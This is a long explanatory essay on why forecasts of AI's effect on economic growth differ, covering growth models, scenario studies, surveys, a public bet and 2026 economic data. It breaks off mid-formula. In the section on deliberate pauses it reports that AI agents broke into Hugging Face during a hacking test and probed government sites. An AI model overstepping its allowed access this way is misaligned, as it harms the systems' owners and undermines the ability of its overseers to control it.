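Moll and Imas include automated research among the assumptions that must hold, but the simplest growth model doesn't strictly require it. If machines could do every job, produced output equal to their own value every 15 months and wore out at 5 percent a year, an economy that saved a quarter of its output would grow by about 15 percent a year with no new technology. Automated research would make such cheap machines far more likely, and if machines stayed expensive, most of the growth would have to come from automated research.

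Research has other weak links besides the shortage of computing power for experiments inside AI companies. Suppose a new drug takes one year to discover and nine years to test and approve. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to nine. The best reply is that the slow steps can be shortened. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, partly because companies ran stages of testing at the same time. Better simulations might also replace some of the tests one day.

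The Foundation for American Innovation also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If TFP started at 100 and rose by 1 point a year, its growth rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by the time it reached 200. If AI raised the yearly gain to 5 points from the same starting point, growth would jump to 5 percent but fall to 2.5 percent within 20 years. Philippon finds that the yearly gain increased only once in 130 years of American data, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. His model fits a past in which people did the research, so we can't infer much from it about an economy in which AI keeps adding researchers.

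### Energy, chips and land

AI also needs infrastructure that takes years to build. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If that doubled every year, in about six years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. The Korea Times article predicts that demand from data centres will push up energy prices, which would keep inflation and interest rates higher and slow growth elsewhere. Sunlight could eventually meet the demand, but companies first have to build the power stations and transmission lines.

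Chips have a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Money could also run short. American spending on AI computing has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to the figures in *Import AI 459*. Four more years at that pace would take it from $219 billion to about $7.7 trillion, roughly a quarter of American GDP. Well before then, spending would have to grow more slowly or the economy much faster.

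People can use land more productively even though they can't make more of it. Suppose land and other natural resources receive 5 percent of income and stay fixed, while everything else becomes unlimited. Output could still rise 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between these resources and everything else is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. Reaching these limits over 15 years would mean growth of about 22 and 9 percent a year, respectively. Land may therefore eventually stop a growth explosion without preventing one from starting, unless it is very hard to replace with other things.

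### Laws and deliberate pauses

Governments can hold growth down by legally requiring people to do work that AI could do. If every prescription needs a doctor's signature, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however good AI is at diagnosis. A country that keeps such rules may fall behind its neighbours, which creates pressure to relax them. But rich countries sometimes give up a technology that works, as Germany did when it closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They conclude that none of them decisively rules it out, which still allows any of them to make it unlikely.

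AI companies can also slow down on purpose, and in 2026 some did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

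These pauses are evidence that greater capability can itself lead people to slow down, which most growth models ignore. But the pauses were too short to limit growth much. A pause of a few weeks delays later AI models by about as long, and businesses can keep adopting existing ones in the meantime. OpenAI still began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. To keep growth in single digits for 15 years, companies and governments would have to hold back for years, and competitors in other countries would have to join them. A serious accident could make that politically possible, but President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI.

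### What GDP can miss

Some of AI's benefits might never show up as growth. Real GDP growth weights the growth of each good by its share of spending. Trammell explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* how this can mislead when people start buying something new. Suppose an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 2 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and people choose to spend half their money on concerts, whose number doesn't grow. Measured growth falls to 1 percent, even though people are better off with both.

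The same could happen with AI. If robots made goods very cheap and people spent most of their income on a few new services that grew slowly, GDP might grow at an ordinary rate while life improved enormously. Trammell thinks GDP could also explode without a similar rise in prosperity. GDP also leaves out free time. If people used higher productivity to work 15 hours a week, they might be much happier while producing no more than before, and labor for any task that still needed a person would become even scarcer.

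GDP can also overstate AI's short-run contribution to growth while missing some of the productivity gains it brings to other firms. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), this is because GDP includes the huge sums that companies spend on AI equipment, but companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense rather than an investment. A central bank that relied on those figures might raise interest rates too far or cut them too soon.

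## Why do forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much?

Forecasts of growth with AI run from about 2.2 percent a year to 30 percent or more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them for the world economy, starting from a historical trend of 2.07 percent. The estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu comes to 2.19 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Compared with the historical trend, 15 years of growth at Acemoglu's rate would leave the world 1.8 percent richer, while 15 years at 30 percent would leave it about 38 times as rich.

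Forecasts differ partly because forecasters make different guesses about a few numbers, such as how much work AI can do and how quickly firms will use it. They multiply these guesses, so moderate disagreements about each one become a very large disagreement about the result. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of model, because some models can't produce very fast growth whatever the inputs.

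### One formula, two answers

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. He started from Hulten's theorem, under which a task becoming cheaper raises productivity in the whole economy by roughly the percentage saving times the task's share of GDP. For example, if tasks that make up 10 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent.

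For AI, this leads to a product of four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up a lot. Automating it is worthwhile only if AI costs less than the worker. The last number is included because firms also pay for buildings and equipment, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

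Acemoglu multiplies four inputs, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, to get a gain of 0.66 percent after ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs in the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent. Both sets of inputs in the table come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator where readers can also enter their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
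|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain after ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Each of the four inputs differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences all move the estimate in the same direction and multiply to a factor of ten. The share of exposed tasks matters most. Aghion and Bunel's gain would have been 2.3 percent if they had used Acemoglu's 20 percent for this share and kept their other numbers, compared with 4.6 percent if they had used only his figure for the cost saving. The cost saving is the easiest input to check, because researchers can measure it in experiments, but it explains relatively little of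 the gap.

Acemoglu's low numbers reflect a judgement about the AI of the time. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), his main finding was that most tasks exposed to AI were low in value, or AI couldn't yet do them reliably, or both. Aghion and Bunel relied on a study of what GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, could do with extra software built around it. They gave a range of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how much of the work is worth automating. The top of that range is nearly 20 times Acemoglu's estimate.

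Both calculations are from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but assumes AI keeps improving. In its experiments on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. At that rate, ten more years would cut the time by about 57 percent. The paper estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade, roughly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate. This assumes that using AI will remain profitable, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. If AI were profitable for only 23 percent of the tasks it could do, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain would fall below 5 percent.

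This formula can't produce explosive growth, even with the most optimistic inputs. If AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the exposed share, the share worth automating and the saving would all be 100 percent. The TFP gain would then equal labour's share of cost, about 57 percent, which is 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the loops described earlier, in which machines build more machines or do research. So people who forecast 30 percent growth are using a different kind of model from Acemoglu's, not just assuming a larger cost saving.

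Forecasts are also easy to confuse because some give a total gain and others a yearly one. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and an OECD estimate that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries. Over ten years, the OECD's upper figure comes to about 14 percent, roughly nine times the Penn Wharton figure.

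### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published a model that projects the path of the American economy from a few inputs of this kind. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three futures, called modest, substantial and extreme. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how important people expect AI to be. The five authors say the views are their own and not necessarily the company's, and that they used Claude to help with research and writing.

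Without AI, their economy grows by 2 percent a year. They divide jobs into cognitive ones (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers, and all the others, where AI has no direct effect. Three inputs do most of the work:

- the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- diffusion, meaning how often people or firms really use AI when one of those tasks comes up
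- the gain in productivity each time they use it

The gain is in natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.30 makes a task 35 percent more productive, 0.45 makes it 57 percent more, and 0.80 makes it 2.2 times as productive.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
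| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

As with Acemoglu and Aghion, no input varies by more than a factor of three, but the product is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Multiplying the product by labour's share of income (60 percent) gives roughly the TFP gain in each column.

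GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, mostly because of automation. When AI takes over a task, firms do it with new capital, much of it computing equipment, and the person who used to do it can produce something else. In the substantial scenario, the product of the three inputs is 0.054, and this shift to capital adds about 0.068. Weak links subtract about 0.020, because the tasks people still do become relatively scarce, and a higher cost of capital subtracts another 0.015. That leaves 0.086, or about 9 percent more GDP. The full model, which also includes the time people spend out of work while looking for new jobs, gives 8.3 percent.

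The result therefore depends on how easily firms can get more capital, which has nothing to do with how good AI is. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily firms could get capital. GDP in 2030 was only 21 percent above the path without AI when capital was hard to get, and 43 percent above it when firms could get as much as they wanted at the old price.

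### How far is 2026 from each scenario?

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and that people used it about 10 percent of the time on those tasks, so it was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 that share reaches 4 percent in their modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. AI use would have to grow about 3-fold, 9-fold or 21-fold in three and a half years to reach those levels.

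Even the starting point is uncertain. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude, which stand in for all use of AI at work. Korinek and colleagues derived the 10 percent from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of American firms were using AI in late 2025, lowering the figure because those firms use AI for only a few of their tasks. Estimates of the gain per task vary even more. Those from field trials and leading firms range from 0.30 to 0.45, but a study of conversations with Claude suggests 1.6, which is twice the extreme scenario's 0.80 and would make people about five times as productive.

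All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026 and hardly differ before the end of 2027, so GDP data for this year and next can't help us much to judge which is closest to the truth. Data on use might help sooner, since 21-fold growth in three and a half years requires use to more than double every year.

The 15 percent growth rate in the extreme scenario covers a single year in which AI spreads very quickly. AI can't keep spreading at that pace for long, because cognitive work makes up only 62 percent of the tasks in the model and AI is already doing nearly half of it. Growth would have to slow unless AI also became much more productive at each task or moved into physical work. The model ends in 2030, so it can't show which of these would happen.

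### Robots and research

Korinek and colleagues say their three scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

In their model, research adds very little extra growth, even in the extreme scenario. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 32 percent. Because ideas get harder to find, a budget increase of that size would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and that would take several decades. By 2030, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

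They get this result because new ideas in their model make workers more productive but never help automate anything, so AI can't improve AI. To account for any speedup from self-improving AI, the user has to choose a higher gain per task. Korinek also worked on the six-year simulation discussed earlier, which does include AI improving AI. He and his colleagues say the new model's estimate of the effect through research is probably too low.

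Several economists who read a draft made the same criticism, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model. The readers included Acemoglu and Benjamin Moll, though Anthropic didn't ask any of them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. Some also doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all.

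### What economists and forecasters expect

A scenario shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are. Karger and colleagues therefore asked people for forecasts. According to Wladawsky-Berger, their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

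Respondents first forecast the American economy for 2030 and 2050, taking everything they believed into account. They then read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. For each one, they said how likely it was and forecast the economy again, assuming it came true.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
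- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can replace any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, finish years of research in months or days, and control robots that are useful in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. But the survey also included a reminder that regulation, social norms or technical problems might delay the use of AI with these abilities.

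The median respondent in every group surveyed, including employees of AI companies, expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent over the medium run. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 2.3 percent growth for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Yet the average economist in the survey put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. Economists who expected growth to stay near its recent trend cited the historical record, slow adoption, an ageing population, political reactions, possible infrastructure shortages and the usual effects of general-purpose technologies.

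According to the investment writer Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the moderate scenario added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth over the next five years. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more surprising because they are so low. Economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, and experts as a whole expected about 4 percent. In the growth models described earlier, AI that could do nearly every job cheaply would raise growth far above 4 percent.

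Economists mostly justified their overall forecasts with reasons to expect the GDP trend to continue, and the history of earlier technologies supports those reasons. But in the rapid scenario, AI can do things no earlier technology could, so that history is a weaker guide to it than to the other two scenarios. It is hard to believe that slow adoption alone could hold growth to 3.5 percent as late as 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to start using AI that was already as cheap and reliable as people. The forecast is more plausible if governments restrict AI or if AI remains unable to do a few essential tasks.

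### Capability or its effects?

Growth forecasts might differ because people disagree about how quickly AI will improve, or about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues could separate these two causes because respondents gave both a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast within it. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about AI's economic effects. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued earlier that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

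Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress can matter more than disagreement about how likely it is. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5 percent with rapid progress and 2.2 percent without it. One gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and the other gives it 60 percent. Their average forecasts are 2.5 and 3.0 percent, only half a percentage point apart. A third economist also gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, but thinks it would bring growth of 15 percent. Her average forecast is 4.8 percent.

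The Anthropic Institute's inputs follow a similar pattern. Between the modest and the extreme scenario, the share of tasks AI affects rises 2.5-fold, while diffusion and the gain per task together rise 8-fold. The comparison isn't exact, because the gain per task partly depends on how good AI is. But two people could agree about which tasks AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree widely about GDP.

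The survey's headline number also leaves out how extreme the less likely outcomes could be, because it uses median forecasts. A median forecast is the middle of what a person thinks might happen. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth has a median forecast of 2.5 percent, the same as someone who is sure of 2.5 percent growth. Weighted by probability, her average forecast is 5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that economists' ranges were much wider for the rapid scenario than for their overall forecasts, so many of them seem to have had little confidence in that 3.5 percent.

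### What the public expects depends on the question

Korinek and colleagues also ran a survey. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker who lost a job to AI would take to find a new occupation. The survey didn't ask about GDP. The researchers converted each person's answers into inputs for the model and ran it.

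The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for about 40 percent of the work it could do. Those answers imply that GDP would be 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, with growth of 5.3 percent a year. For the middle half of respondents, the implied growth rate ranged from about 3 to 10 percent. Respondents were just as divided on the inputs. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

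Members of the public in Karger's survey, asked directly about growth, gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent. The two surveys were months apart and used different samples, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a gap this large suggests that many people hold beliefs about AI that, at least in this model, would make the economy grow about twice as fast as they expect. They may not have thought through what those beliefs imply, or they may doubt, as many economists do, that useful technology leads so directly to growth.

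The 5.3 percent is only partly the public's forecast, though. The researchers took every input they hadn't asked about, such as how easily firms can get capital, from their substantial scenario. This will have pulled the forecast towards that scenario, which is where it ended up. Only 3,259 people, fewer than a third, gave usable answers to all five questions, so those who were least sure about AI may have been left out.

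### What company leaders predict

The heads of AI companies have predicted larger changes than most people in these surveys did. Karger and colleagues quote two predictions from 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that whole classes of jobs would disappear while AI created unprecedented wealth. Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years.

Neither of these gives a growth rate, but the Anthropic Institute's model offers a rough way to translate Amodei's prediction into one. Unemployment is 4.6 percent in the model's substantial scenario and 11.9 percent in its extreme one, so Amodei's prediction requires close to 15 percent growth in his own company's model. Outside the model, high unemployment can come with no growth. American unemployment reached almost 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, when output had fallen.

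Leaders of AI companies see new models before anyone else, but they also need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and forecasting extraordinary growth helps with that. Klement suspects a similar bias in Karger's survey, where the AI experts were more optimistic about growth than the other groups. However, some of those experts were policy researchers with nothing to sell. And if people inside the companies generally knew the leaders' larger claims to be true, employees would probably forecast growth of more than 2.5 percent.

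### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether AI would cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which they agreed on the social network X. William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth. Moll, who had argued jointly with Alex Imas that double-digit growth was extremely unlikely, and one other person staked $240,000 against it.

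The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The rise has to be above the previous peak. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 in a deep recession, a return to 100 wouldn't count, even though that is growth of almost 18 percent. Only human beings count as persons, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would win the bet by about the start of 2030.

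The odds are 4 to 1. A bettor on fast growth loses $1 if it doesn't happen and gains $4 if it does, so with a probability *p* of fast growth, the bet breaks even when:

4 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of 20 percent. If both sides cared only about the money, MacAskill's side would have to think the chance was higher than that and Moll's side that it was lower, but we can't tell by how much. MacAskill might believe 25 percent or 90 percent, and Moll might believe 15 percent or practically zero.

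Even the 20 percent dividing line is doubtful, because the bettors will probably be richer if the economy grows by 15 percent in a year, and a given sum will then matter less to them. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to everyone in that future. The $4 prize is then worth only $2, which raises the break-even probability to about 33 percent. Somebody who thought fast growth had a 25 percent chance should then refuse to bet on it at these odds and be happy to bet against it.

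The bettors also had motives besides profit. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks rather than to MacAskill. All the bettors gain some attention for their views. Nobody has put the money aside, so each side has to trust the other to pay as much as seven years later. This makes the bet worth slightly less to both sides, though they can keep their money invested in the meantime.

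The bet doesn't show whether people expect disaster, either. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, thinks growth will most likely remain at about 5 percent a year until everyone dies. He could sensibly bet against 15 percent growth while expecting AI to change the world more than anyone else in the argument does. The outcome also depends heavily on the deadline, because Moll's side would win even if growth took off in 2035.

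## What do the data show up to late 2026?

There is strong evidence that AI systems have become much more capable, but the evidence for economic effects gets weaker at each step from capability to GDP. The best systems can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more, and companies pay tens of billions of dollars a year to use them. Programmers produce far more code with AI, but only somewhat more finished software. American productivity is growing no faster than it did in 2024, when far fewer people used AI at work.

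### What AI systems can do

METR measures capability by how long a task takes a person. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give AI models the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon still fails some one-hour tasks. If *b* were 1, it would fail a fifth of them.

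| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test date) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time.

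METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that estimates above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do nearly all the tasks fails too few for researchers to tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore stopped working well once the horizon passed 16 hours.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used, is less likely to reach a ceiling because Epoch can add harder tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress is fast, but by this measure it didn't speed up much further in 2026.

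Both measures favour tasks whose answers researchers can check. They are good evidence that AI progress has not stalled, but neither shows how much more a law firm or a hospital can produce with AI.

### Who uses AI, and what they pay

In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. About eight months later, 22 percent said so in response to the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Older Census figures aren't directly comparable because the question was worded differently. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and Korinek and colleagues note that the 18 percent of firms that reported using it employed 32 percent of workers.

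The Census share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. In the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, the share of all work done with AI grows at about the same average rate. But the Census figure counts a firm once, whether one person uses a chatbot or the whole staff uses AI all day. If firms that already use AI are also using it more, total use is growing faster than in the modest scenario.

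Revenue suggests that they are. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the OpenAI figure is uncertain because it was far above the figure of about $40 billion reported in August. Even so, revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI.

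Together the two companies would be taking in about $135 billion a year, some of it from abroad. That is less than half a percent of American GDP, which is over $30 trillion. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much customers gain, because a $20 subscription might save someone an hour a month or an hour a day.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending. The spending reflects how much the companies expect to earn from AI, and they could be wrong.

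### More code, slightly more software

Any effect on output should appear first in programming. In a study by He and colleagues, 802 developers made about twice as many code submissions as at baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

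The gap between coding and releases fits Narayanan's estimate that writing and debugging made up only a third of a software engineer's work. If that third is done 2.8 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, engineers finish about 27 percent more projects. The match may be partly coincidence, since coding activity isn't the same as coding speed.

The flat downloads are harder to interpret. People have limited time for new apps, so a programmer who releases twice as many may only split the same downloads among them. New products also take time to gain users. And companies write a lot of software for their own use, which isn't counted in downloads but could still make them more productive.

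Profits show a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That share doesn't rise when a firm's gains grow from small to large, because the firm was already counted. AI could also make every firm in an industry more productive without raising profits, if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers.

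So far, the studies support a large effect on one task, a modest effect on finished products and no clear effect on what customers use. Firms may still be investing in the reorganisation that the productivity J-curve describes, or the gains may simply be small.

### Building data centres and using them

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output was therefore about 1.1 percent higher than in the previous quarter. A month earlier, the Bureau's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put the annual rate at 3.4 percent. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the upward revision came mainly from new figures for investment and consumer spending.

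We can learn little about the trend from one strong quarter. Quarterly U.S. growth rates since the start of 2025 range from 0.1 to 4.3 percent, including 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

AI contributed to the strong quarter, mostly through construction and equipment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. Consumer spending also grew, at 3.8 percent, so AI wasn't the only cause.

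A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody gets much use out of it later. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians count the $10 billion as investment and subtract the imports, which leaves $4 billion of American production. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays higher but construction adds nothing to growth that year. If it then stops building, GDP falls by $4 billion. Construction keeps adding to growth only if companies spend more on it every year.

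Chip imports held back growth in the third quarter, and data centre construction may have reduced other kinds of building. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent. Rainey says data centres crowded out home building, but Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates and reports that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

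Using AI raises GDP by letting an accountant or a warehouse produce more in an hour, a gain that would continue if construction stopped. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios include only this kind of gain. Anthropic says the model leaves out the extra demand created by data-centre construction. So 4.3 percent isn't evidence for the substantial scenario, even though it looks close to the 5.4 percent growth that scenario reaches by 2030.

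The building effect may grow before much of the other effect is visible. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), expects American growth next year to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending, driven by AI and defence.

### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour is a better indicator of the effects of using AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1 percent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). These figures predate the upward revision to GDP, so they will probably rise a little.

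The same quarter of 2025 shows why the yearly figure is the better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, which the Bureau later raised to 5.2 percent. But the first report put growth over the full year at only 1.9 percent.

US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. This period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it harder to credit AI with the faster growth. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. It grew by 2.1 percent over the latest year, so growth has slowed while AI use has risen. AI probably didn't cause the slowdown, but growth was strongest when fewer people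 used AI, so these figures are poor evidence that AI caused the faster growth since 2019.

We shouldn't expect to see much effect yet in any case. If AI makes 1.4 percent of work 35 to 57 percent more productive, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, it has raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year over three years. In March 2026, new data and revisions changed the government's estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 by twice that much.

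The job figures also show little sign of disruption. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, and had 7.5 million job openings. Total hours worked rose by 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter. These totals could hide damage to particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study found no widespread displacement, but it did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

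Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, but the decline began before AI could have had much influence, as Axios notes in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) worked out what we should see in economic data before a growth explosion. By "singularity" he means a point after which better computers and AI make growth rise faster and faster. He considers it reached when growth passes 20 percent a year.

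Nordhaus's first test was whether people were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that were improving fastest, which would raise overall growth. He found that the share was falling slightly, another instance of the cost disease.

The other tests concern production. In his model, the growth rate is:

growth = (capital's share × growth of effective capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

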